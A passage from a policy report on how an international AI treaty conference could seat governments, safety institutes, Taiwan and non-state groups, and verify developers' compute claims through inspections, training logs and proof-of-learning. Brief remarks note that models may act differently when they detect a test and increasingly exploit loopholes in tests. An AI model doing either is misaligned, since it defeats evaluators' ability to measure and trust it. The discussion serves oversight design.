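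The best arrangement would probably combine the two roles. Institutes would advise their delegations during negotiations and sit under their own names on a technical committee. The committee could decide, for example, how to count the compute used to make synthetic data, while governments would set the compute limit.

### What bank regulators do without a treaty

Central banks and banking supervisors sit on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and write its standards themselves, instead of advising diplomats. Central bank governors from a group of rich countries created the committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid. Its members decide by consensus, and their standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

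In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, although most had no part in writing it.

At the start of 2009 the committee had members from only 13 countries, and Japan was the only one outside Europe and North America. The financial crisis had damaged their claim to know best, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had asked the bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. In March the committee admitted authorities from Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea. In June it added Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey. This brought membership to 27 jurisdictions in about three months, whereas the IAEA's members have still not ratified a larger Board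 after more than 25 years.

An AI committee could bring in China and India just as quickly, and the G20 might again provide the political push. According to LBC, Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Trump's opposition to global regulation would be a serious obstacle, since the Basel model needs every important regulator to agree.

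It also needs regulators that can turn a standard into a rule. Of the nine bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office has much power to do this. China could send its Cyberspace Administration, but the United States has no federal body that can refuse permission for a training run. CAISI could agree to a standard, but it would then have to ask American companies to follow it voluntarily.

Even banking regulators sometimes fail to carry out what they have agreed. The last part of the Basel III standards was due to take effect in January 2023, but American regulators did not propose rules to implement it until that July. In 2014 the Basel Committee's own reviewers found that the EU's capital rules fell materially short of the standard. The committee could publish that finding but had no power to impose penalties.

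Banking can tolerate some delay because a bank with too little capital may survive for years. A ban on dangerous training runs leaves less room for error, since one prohibited run could produce the model that states wanted to prevent. A regulators' committee could therefore write and update the methods for measuring compute, but states should put the compute limit and the duty to enforce it in a treaty.

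### Several agencies from one country

The United States would have trouble choosing a single AI body to send. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) lists NIST, the parent of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), only as an agency they had to consult. The NSA sets the classified threshold that determines which models the system covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

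In October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its head, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISSI might be the best body to tell a delegate how the United States tests models, but the delegate would have to ask the NSA about the threshold and the White House about policy.

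A conference should let the United States decide which of these agencies speaks for it. On the Basel Committee the United States has four members: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two other banking regulators. Because the committee decides by consensus, four seats do not give the United States four votes. An AI technical committee could let each state send several experts but take only one position on any decision. Each state would name its lead agency in writing and could name different agencies for different subjects.

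### When an institute contradicts its government

An AI institute might find that a new model could help someone attack a power grid while its government is telling the conference that no limits are necessary. If the institute is only an adviser, the government can tell it to keep quiet. Central bankers can often disagree with a finance minister because the law makes them hard to dismiss, but AI institutes rarely have such protection.

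CAISI shows how exposed an institute can be to politics. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director would fill in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though they were describing a risk, not a documented case. Others thought closer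 ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

A conference can make interference with an institute harder to hide, even though it can't make the institute independent. States could agree that every institute on the technical committee must submit its full test reports by a fixed date, before governments present their positions. A second institute would then repeat the most important tests. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute has argued for being open about a test's purpose and method while keeping secret any details that would help an attacker. This rule would also suit the conference.

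The government could still disagree with its institute about what to do. A test can show that a model gives useful help to an attacker, but ministers have to decide whether the risk justifies stopping the model's development. A government that feared an unwelcome result could also get around the rule by telling its institute not to run the test, though other delegations could at least ask why the report was missing.

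### The EU beside its members

The EU and France both belong to the institutes' network, so Europe is already represented twice in some technical work. This causes little trouble when members are comparing tests, but in a treaty negotiation, states would need to know whether the Commission or a national government had the authority to agree to a given article.

Who speaks for an EU country would depend on the subject. The EU has already legislated on general-purpose models, so the Commission would probably speak for all 27 members on most duties for commercial developers. Member states remain responsible for national security, so France, for example, would have to speak for itself about a military AI training run.

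Environmental treaties have a workable rule for dividing votes between the EU and its member states. Under Article 18 of the UN climate convention, the EU may cast as many votes as it has member states that are parties, but it may not vote if any of them votes separately. If an AI treaty used this rule and all 27 member states joined, they and the EU would have at most 27 votes between them. The Basel Committee also has members from both levels, since national authorities kept their seats when the EU joined in 2014 through the European Central Bank.

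### A place for Taiwan

Taiwan's government, which regulates TSMC, would have no vote and perhaps no seat at a conference open only to UN members. The UN has recognised the government in Beijing as the only representative of China since 1971. Taiwan could accept inspections by separate agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities, but it would then have to accept rules that others wrote for its most important industry.

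Territories that are not sovereign states often take part through a larger state. Seroo (2025), in *'Soft Recognition' Enabling Participation of Self-Determination Groups in Inter-Governmental Organisations*, gives the examples of Flanders and Wallonia in Belgium and Quebec in Canada, which have worked through their national delegations at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. California, which regulates many frontier developers, could join an American delegation in the same way if Washington agreed. Almost all the arrangements Seroo describes need the larger state's consent. Taiwan would need Beijing's permission to sit in a Chinese delegation, and its government would almost certainly refuse to ask for it.

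The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a better model because it avoids the question of statehood. Article XII of its founding agreement lets a "separate customs territory" join if it has full autonomy over its external trade and the other matters the agreement covers. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, and has the same rights and duties as other members, including a vote. It had applied in 1990, but governments agreed to let China join first, and China became a member three weeks before Taiwan.

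The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) calls all its members "economies". China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined at the same time in 1991, with Taiwan using the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' meetings instead of attending. For several years the envoy was Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, so this arrangement has already brought a leading chipmaker into meetings with heads of government. APEC's decisions are not binding, which makes it easier for China to tolerate Taiwan's presence.

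The WTO formula is the better choice for a binding AI treaty. States could open the treaty to "any state or separate customs territory" with full control over its chip exports and the companies that make chips or run data centres. Taiwan would meet this test and take on duties in its own name. Hong Kong might also apply, so the drafters would need to decide whether it really controlled those matters separately from Beijing.

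China could still block the wording at a conference that worked by consensus. It has accepted Taiwan's participation when the name did not suggest statehood, and it would gain from a treaty that opened Taiwanese chip factories to inspection. But relations have worsened since it accepted the WTO and APEC formulas. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, on an invitation that had to be renewed each year. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a government that Beijing distrusted. A right to take part that was written into the treaty would be much harder to withdraw than a yearly invitation.

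If China rejected the WTO formula, states could adapt one from a Pacific fisheries treaty adopted in 2000, which lets a "fishing entity" accept the treaty's rules through a separate document and take part in decisions. Taiwan, which has a large tuna fleet, joined the treaty's commission on those terms, and China is also a member. A "chip-producing entity" would be an odd legal category, but it would let Taiwan help write the rules for factories that only its government can open to inspectors.

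## Which other non-state actors should be admitted?

A treaty conference should admit independent evaluators and scientists for their expertise, and trade unions and groups from countries without frontier developers for the people they represent. It should admit campaign groups mainly because they monitor the other participants and report to the public. Studies of earlier talks suggest that a few places with speaking rights are more useful than many silent observers. Many likely candidates come from rich countries and depend on AI companies or a few donors, so the conference should reserve places for other regions and check who funds each group.

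### Three accounts from the climate talks

*Normative arguments for non-state actor participation in international policymaking processes* (Nasiritousi, Hjerpe and Bäckstrand, 2016) distinguishes three arguments for including non-state actors in international talks. Functionalism values their expertise, which can lead to better decisions. Neocorporatism holds that groups whose interests are affected by a decision should help make it, much as employers and unions do at the International Labour Organization. Democratic pluralism values many competing voices because they can improve the process itself, for example by making it more open.

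The table extends these accounts to candidates for AI talks.

| Candidate | Best reason for admission | Functionalism | Neocorporatism | Democratic pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Knowledge | Admits | Does not admit | Admits |
| Academic scientists | Knowledge | Admits | Does not admit | Admits |
| Human rights and safety groups | Watching over the others | Admits specialists only | Admits those that affected people have authorised | Admits |
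| Trade unions | Representation | Admits on workplace questions | Admits | Admits |
| Groups from countries without frontier developers | Representation | Admits on local risks | Admits | Admits |

Nasiritousi and colleagues examined the views of government delegates and outsiders at the annual UN climate conferences. The groups differed in emphasis, but neocorporatism was the most popular account overall. However, the study measured only the opinions of people who already had a place at the talks. Neocorporatism is also harder to apply to AI, because the future victims of an AI accident are harder to identify than islanders who are losing land to the sea.

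States could admit non-state actors on different grounds for different parts of the conference. They could choose participants in technical sessions for their expertise, give organisations that represent affected people speaking time in the plenary, and open the public meetings and draft texts to a much wider range of groups.

### Evaluators and scientists

METR, a nonprofit research group in California, tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks without human help. Its staff could tell delegates how much a result changes when a tester gives the model better tools, or how a model might behave differently if it detects a test. Unlike a government institute, METR does not report to a ministry that could stop it from sharing this information.

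Evaluators that are independent of governments may still depend on developers. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free computing credits and needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A company that disliked its findings could refuse access next time. Commercial auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest, since developers pay their fees. All evaluators would also gain from a treaty that made outside testing compulsory. They should therefore advise on how to test models, but leave states to decide who may do the testing.

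Academic scientists usually have less access to unreleased models and more freedom to criticise them. But some professors own shares in developers, consult for them or depend on them for computing time, so academics should disclose their interests like everyone else. National academies of science could nominate them. This would help researchers whose universities did not want to send anyone, and whom the Global Dialogue's rules would have kept out.

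### Unions and the climate constituencies

The International Trade Union Confederation says its affiliated unions have about 190 million members. How much unions should contribute to the negotiations depends on the treaty. A limit on training compute would affect most jobs only indirectly, by slowing the arrival of systems that could replace workers. But if the treaty relied on employees to report secret training runs, unions could tell delegates how employers treat whistleblowers and which protections work.

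The UN climate convention offers a way to hear from such groups without hearing from each one. Its secretariat sorts observer organisations into nine constituencies: business, environmental groups, farmers, indigenous peoples, local government, researchers, trade unions, women and gender, and youth. Each constituency names contact people, who arrange its speeches and share out passes when a room is too small. Observers must be nonprofits, and they can attend only some of the smaller negotiating groups.

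The UN climate talks had 1,490 accredited organisations in 2011, according to *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013). If each organisation had spoken for two minutes, the speeches would have taken about 50 hours, compared with 18 minutes for one speech from each of the nine constituencies.

Members of the same constituency may disagree, however. Environmental groups at the climate talks divide their speaking time between two rival networks. In AI talks, a safety group that wants to halt frontier training and a human rights group that worries mainly about police surveillance would struggle to agree on a joint speech. They should have separate constituencies, as should frontier developers and businesses that only use AI.

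### Campaigners and the landmine treaty

Campaign groups seldom have members who can vote out their leaders. Critics argue that these groups should make their case to their own governments. Dannenmaier (2013), in *Examining the Non-State Role in International Governance*, cites the American diplomat John Bolton, who objected that international forums let advocates reargue positions they have already argued at home. Dannenmaier disagrees. He thinks popular consent should matter in international law as it does in national law, and that people who help shape a rule are more likely to support it at home.

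The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is the best-known case of campaigners shaping a treaty. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) backed him at once, according to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*.

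Red Cross surgeons had treated mine victims for years, and in 1996 the organisation published a study, backed by senior military officers, that questioned how useful mines were in battle. The campaign's members pressed their own governments. Both organisations attended the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 as observers. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, compared the mood to "a big family reunion" of campaigners, the Red Cross, UN staff and sympathetic delegations.

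Human Rights Watch (2011) claimed that civil society "largely set the agenda" on banning landmines. It had helped to found the campaign and so had a reason to credit it, but governments did too. The treaty's preamble recognises the efforts of the campaign and the Red Cross (copy published by the Parliament of Guyana), and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website attributes the success largely to their work with a core group of states.

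It is less clear that the campaign spoke for the people injured by mines. Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, disputes that the campaign made international law more democratic and sees the treaty as a step in the growth of a transnational elite. Beier doubts that the campaign represented a global civil society and draws attention to the views of people in the most heavily mined areas. Both objections concern whom the campaigners represented, not whether they were right about landmines.

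The landmine talks are a poor model for the final bargaining over an AI treaty. Rutherford notes in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that states negotiated by majority voting and without the support of many major powers. The United States left the Oslo talks after the other states rejected its proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, Axworthy said those states "were not prepared to pay any price" to keep the United States in. A country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer even if the United States keeps its mines, but a limit on AI training that left out the United States and China would miss most frontier models.

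Even the mine ban has suffered from the absence of major powers. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Campaigners could probably help an AI treaty most before negotiations begin, by persuading governments to give a mandate for talks.

### Does access change outcomes?

The landmine treaty is only one case, but Böhmelt and Betzold (2013), in *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, compared many environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998. States made stronger commitments where environmental groups had more access and where more of them took part. Böhmelt and Betzold do not claim that access caused the difference. Governments may admit these groups when they already intend to reach an ambitious agreement, and exclude them when the stakes are high.

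Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi (2013), in *Is There a Democracy–Civil Society Paradox in Global Environmental Governance?*, studied treaty ratification, which comes after negotiation, using data on 153 countries from 1973 to 2006. Environmental groups helped bring about ratification, but had less effect in democracies, perhaps because voters there have other ways to put pressure on a government. The study counted groups within each country, so it is better evidence of the effect of lobbying at home than of admitting groups to negotiations.

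Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* is the most useful study for designing admission rules. It compares how many outsiders took part in 15 decision-making bodies, across eight organisations between 1975 and 2017, with how many policies each body adopted, and finds no general relationship. Participation was associated with more policies when outsiders had an active role, such as speaking at meetings, and when their numbers were fairly modest. When they could only watch, or came in large numbers, the relationship disappeared or turned negative.

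This supports giving a small number of groups a real chance to speak. But Vikberg counted policies without judging their quality, and standing organisations that adopt many decisions differ from a conference that has to produce one treaty.

Some governments take outsiders into their own delegations as advisers. *Civil society participation in global governance* (Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer, 2013) examines why they do this despite the risk of leaks and public disagreement. It covers delegations to the climate conferences from 1995 to 2005 and pairs each country with every other. A government with many ties to other states through international organisations was about 5 to 7 per cent more likely to include civil society if the other country in the pair had recently done so. The quality of a government's civil service made no significant difference, although governments with weak civil services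 should need outside expertise most.

Böhmelt and colleagues also surveyed 50 government delegates at the 2011 conference in Durban. Among those whose delegations included civil society, 79 per cent agreed that this made it easier to win citizens' support for the government's position. Only 42 per cent thought it important that the outsiders be able to speak for the delegation. Governments therefore seem to have wanted public approval at least as much as advice. The researchers did not test whether the outsiders changed the treaty, and they quote a review that found only "episodic" evidence that civil society made agreements more effective.

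Gampfer's experiments suggest that the public cares who attends. He and a colleague showed people recruited online a fictitious national delegation to the climate talks. Adding an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association to a delegation of officials hardly changed how people rated the talks. But ratings fell sharply when people learned that a delegation would lose its civil society members the following year, and rose when they learned that it would gain some. The case was imaginary, but the reactions suggest that states should admit outsiders only on terms they expect to keep. The Council of Europe did the opposite when it let observers into its AI negotiations and then closed the drafting group.

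Non-state actors may be harder to satisfy than the public. *The stakeholder model paradox* (2018) cites recent studies finding that non-state actors do not see more open international organisations as more legitimate.

Their experience of the AI summits may help explain why. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers invite civil society to speak on panels but seldom let it shape the agenda or the decisions. Few civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit. In Paris in 2025, they joined working groups but had restricted access to the main summit. In New Delhi in February 2026, India put civil society sessions on the official programme and opened the summit to the public, but kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

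Civil society groups raised similar complaints at a meeting immediately after the Global Dialogue in Geneva. They and other participants asked for more openness about how the organisers shaped the agenda and used the papers they received, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, also published the article by Hickok and colleagues. Both accounts come from people who want more influence, but the restrictions they describe are specific enough for others to check. A treaty conference could answer much of the complaint by publishing each paper it receives and having the chair reply in writing to the main proposals.

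### Can a charity have more say than a small country?

Developing countries have often objected that access for outsiders weakens them. Daugirdas reports in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that, during a dispute over access to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in the early 2000s, developing countries complained that some NGOs, particularly those from rich countries, had a "stronger voice in the Fund and Bank than many smaller, developing countries".

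A small country, unlike a charity, would have a vote at a treaty conference, but votes come late, and its delegates have to follow the talks first. Böhmelt and colleagues found that the United States sent an average of about 71 people to the climate conferences, while the Bahamas sent two. Two delegates could not cover four drafting groups meeting at once. A Californian safety group with ten experts at an AI conference could easily know more about the current draft than a two-person delegation, and delegates from other countries might start to rely on the group's account of it.

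Northern groups can also strengthen small countries' position in negotiations. In the 1990s a London legal charity, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, advised the Alliance of Small Island States in the climate talks and helped it draft proposals to pursue goals the islands had set themselves. A technical group could advise countries without AI experts in the same way, provided that their governments chose it and could dismiss it.

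Authoritarian governments have a less sympathetic reason for keeping civil society out. Daugirdas explains that they fear their domestic critics will use international organisations to get round them. But civil society groups may be the only way for citizens of such a country to tell the conference that their government is hiding a training project. The conference should listen to small states' complaints about unequal resources, but it should not let any government block the admission of its own critics.

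Regional quotas would prevent the largest groups from taking every place. The UN's Committee on World Food Security has a civil society body that reserves places for 11 kinds of organisation, including small farmers' and fishers' groups, and for 17 regions. An AI conference could divide the speaking places in each constituency equally among Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, Eastern Europe, and the Western countries. It would have to check who controls each applicant, since an American group could otherwise claim an African place by opening an office in Nairobi.

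Travel money would also help and need not cost much. At an assumed $5,000 a trip, bringing 50 people to four sessions would cost $1 million. Hickok and colleagues warn that paying for travel is not enough, because groups also need technical knowledge, research and time to prepare their own agenda. States could therefore pay for a small team of analysts that any eligible group could consult between sessions. They should offer the same help to small governments first, because those governments will have to vote on the treaty and carry it out.

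### Who pays for the advice?

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most thorough rules on outsiders of any UN body, and they came from a dispute about money. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become WHO's second-largest contributor, after the United States, and almost all of its money went to projects the foundation had selected. Developing countries then led the push for rules, according to Daugirdas. WHO's members adopted them in 2016 as the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors.

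WHO's framework for non-state actors has four categories: NGOs, private companies and their associations, philanthropic foundations, and academic institutions. Before working with an organisation, WHO staff examine its aims, governance and funding, and assess the risk of a conflict of interest. They publish details of the organisations in an online register. WHO will not work with the tobacco or arms industries. If a charity is not independent of a company, WHO treats it as part of the private sector.

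An AI conference should copy this arm's-length rule, because it deals with the front groups that ECOSOC's self-certification misses. The conference would ask whether a developer supplies much of a group's income, has a seat on its board or can stop it from publishing. A group that failed this test could still attend, but would have to sit with the industry.

The conference's own staff should judge whether an applicant is independent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI rules, discloses that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for it, and names two Microsoft employees among its advisers. It also declares no conflicts of interest. That declaration may well be right, and the report gives readers enough information to judge it, but the conference should not treat an applicant's own declaration as final.

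Disclosure also has to come early. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. Nothing suggests that the arrangement spoiled the test, but delegates who learned of such a payment after relying on a group's evidence would have good reason to feel misled.

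Many AI safety groups take no money from developers and depend on a few donors who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Reliance on such donors is a weaker reason for suspicion than a commercial interest, since most campaign groups have donors who share their aims. But a donor can have a commercial interest too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Groups should therefore disclose their main donors' names and those donors' investments in AI companies.

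Too many groups with the same donor would cause a different problem. If one donor supported eight of the twelve safety groups at a conference, delegates might mistake one school of thought for eight independent opinions. The conference could limit groups that get most of their money from the same source to two speaking places in total, including groups whose donors oppose AI regulation. Groups without a speaking place could still attend and submit papers.

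## How could a claim of capacity be verified?

A treaty conference could check most claims of capacity with methods that already work, such as inspecting data centres, comparing records from different companies, repeating small parts of a training run and interviewing the engineers. An applicant only has to prove what it did, which is easier than proving that it did nothing else. Benchmark scores are weak evidence on their own, because a company can copy much of a rival's ability. A panel from several countries' AI institutes should judge the evidence, since a developer's own government has too large a stake in the result.

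### "At least" and "at most"

A developer that wants a place at the conference has to prove that it used at least a certain amount of compute, but once a treaty limits training, it will have to prove that it used no more than a certain amount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between checking that a country's nuclear declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. A correct declaration is enough to verify that a developer did something a rule requires, but verifying that it did nothing a rule forbids also takes a complete declaration, because a single secret data centre could hold the forbidden run.

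Suppose a developer declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the conference admits developers that have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors can stop once they have confirmed half of the run, since anything else they found would only raise the total. If a treaty instead set a ceiling of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to confirm the whole run and also show that the developer had not continued training on undeclared chips.

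How an uncertain measurement is treated should depend on its purpose. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips may work at anything from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their full speed. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second ran for 60 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at half speed and about 1.0 × 10²⁵ at a fifth of full speed. An inspector enforcing a ceiling on training should assume a high speed, so that nobody can hide extra training by claiming that their chips ran slowly. A panel deciding on admission should assume a low speed unless the applicant's records justify a higher one.

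Evidence filed for admission could later help to enforce the treaty. A developer that had proved it owned 10,000 chips in March 2027 could not easily tell inspectors two years later that it had owned only 6,000, and the inspectors could ask where any missing chips had gone. They could not rely on the file alone, because the applicant chose which run to describe and may own other chips. Some developers might not apply for fear of helping future inspectors. States should therefore tell applicants before they file who will be able to use the evidence later.

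### Chips, electricity and invoices

| Evidence of training | What it shows | How an applicant could fake it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and a data-centre inspection | The applicant has enough chips | Borrow chips, or move them between sites ahead of the inspectors | Suppliers, and the site's location and size |
| Electricity readings | The chips were working on given dates | Run pointless calculations | Energy costs and how busy the site is |
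| Cloud invoices | The applicant paid for a number of chip-hours | Collude with the cloud company, or use the chips for other work | Prices and the timing of projects |
| Training logs and checkpoints | How the model changed during training | Invent checkpoints, or join two runs together | Training methods and unfinished models |
| Proof-of-learning | Repeating part of the training gives the recorded result | Choose a starting point or data that leads cheaply to the finished model | Parameters, data and code for the repeated parts |
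| Proof-of-training-data | The applicant trained on the data it declared | Combine several known tricks | All the training data, parameters and code |

Chip records, electricity readings and invoices show only that a company's chips were busy, and they may have been serving customers rather than training a model. These records are more convincing when they come from different companies. If a cloud provider's invoices, a utility's meter readings and the developer's own logs all show a run that began on 4 October, stopped for two days in November and ended in January, the developer would have needed help from both other companies to fake it. This check is weaker for Google, which is its own cloud provider, although it still buys electricity.

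Electricity readings are better evidence of when chips were working than of how much they computed. The energy needed for each operation depends on the type of chip, the number format and the outside temperature. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for a working paper, similarly considered staff interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly close to ready, but expected cheats to get round most monitoring hardware until engineers had made substantial progress. One proposed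 device would copy the data passing between chips, but storing all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

Both reviews assume the cheater is a government determined to hide a violation. A company that exaggerates its record to become an observer has less to gain and fewer resources, so a conference can accept weaker proof than an arms inspector would.

Interviews suit admission particularly well because delegates want the engineers' knowledge more than the model. A panel could ask several engineers separately what went wrong during a training run, then compare their answers with the logs. A company that had bought its model would struggle to find employees who had trained it. It could hire engineers from the original developer, but they would bring the experience that delegates need.

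### Repeating part of the training

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the software measures the model's errors on a batch of data and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. Developers routinely save copies of the parameters along the way, known as checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using these copies as evidence:

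1. The developer gives a verifier its checkpoints, a record of the data it used between them, and settings such as the size of each step.
2. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them.
3. The verifier compares the new parameters with the recorded ones, allowing for small random differences between chips.

According to *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a proof that a developer trained a model must take fewer resources to check than to produce, and more to fake. Jia and colleagues argued that a cheat who worked backwards from a finished model would need at least as much computation as honest training. Later researchers found ways to cheat with less. A cheat can choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the finished model, or design data that pushes the parameters towards those of the finished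 model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making these proofs resistant to cheating and applying them to very large models as unsolved problems.

Some ways of falsifying a training log matter less for admission than for regulation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could replace data points in the log with others that would have changed the model in almost the same way. That could deceive a regulator looking for forbidden data, but the developer would still have done roughly the amount of training it declared.

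A developer could also start from a model someone else had trained. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem for a public data trust that wants to know whether a company has trained only on the trust's data. An accurate log would still show how much compute the applicant itself had used. The panel should ask where the starting parameters came from before crediting the applicant with everything the finished model can do.

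Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a stricter test, which they call proof-of-training-data. It relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just seen. For any piece of training data *d* and checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average error of *W* on data the developer held back − error of *W* on *d*

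If the developer used *d* when it claims, this figure should jump at the next checkpoint. If most of the declared data produces no jump, the developer probably did not train on it.

The test can catch a developer that claims to have trained on more data than it used, which is the lie an admission panel should worry about most. Choi and colleagues simulated this by leaving out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data. By examining only 1 per cent of the training data, they could consistently tell which parts of a run had data missing, even when little was missing. A verifier would then repeat the training only where something looked wrong. The researchers' new checks would need about 1.3 per cent of the original run's compute.

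The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 8.8 billion tokens of text. This took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU's threshold for powerful models. The effect grew stronger in larger models, up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but a panel should not reject an applicant on this test alone.

The method also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Reinforcement learning is one of the most important of these, so the method covers a shrinking share of what makes a model capable.

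Choi and colleagues propose that software calculate the initial parameters and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset, so that cheats cannot invent a convenient starting point. Changing a single character in the dataset would then produce a completely different order. Developers have to do this before training begins, so few applicants will have done it if a conference counts only runs that finished before states agreed to negotiate. Governments could ask developers to adopt the method now, since it costs very little.

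A developer can overstate the compute it used for a real training run. Baker and colleagues warn that it might count the same work more than once, or submit code padded with calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates, but padded code is harder to detect. The model's performance provides a partial check. If a model supposedly used ten times as much compute as its rivals but performs no better, the developer should have to explain why.

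Many developers would object most to the loss of secrecy. Choi and colleagues' test requires developers to reveal their data, parameters and code. The researchers suggest running it on a computer cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes outside verifiers who would be legally bound to secrecy. Applicants for admission have a simpler option. A developer that has to prove only that it has at least a certain capacity can submit the records of an older model whose secrets have lost much of their value. It could put its current model through the capability test by giving ordinary access, without revealing the model's parameters.

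Cryptographers hope to solve the problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer commits to a fixed dataset and set of parameters, and proves that training on the data produced the parameters. Auditors can later request calculations on the data and parameters. Researchers are only beginning to build prototypes of such proofs, so a conference in the next year or two could not rely on them.

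### What capability tests miss

To compare an applicant's model with models that have been in wide use for a year, a panel needs tests on which the best models still get different scores. Such tests soon become too easy. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Once older models reach similar scores, an applicant cannot use the test to show that its model is better.

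Performance on long tasks is also difficult to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Writing longer tasks is slow, partly because people may have to spend days completing them for comparison. A result of "at least 16 hours" might satisfy a panel today, but it won't help rank applicants once models that have been in wide use for a year can achieve it too.

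The panel could write new problems for each round of applications and give them to the applicant's model and the older models under the same conditions. It should also choose the prompts, because changing the prompt can significantly alter a model's score, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The examiners would have to read some answers themselves, since models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, according to Bengio and colleagues.

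Even a reliable score does not show who developed a model's abilities. A company can obtain much of a rival's ability with far less compute by distilling the rival's outputs. Jia and colleagues considered a related way to cheat their proof, in which someone makes an altered copy of a model that performs as well as the original. On a benchmark, such a copy looks like an independent achievement.

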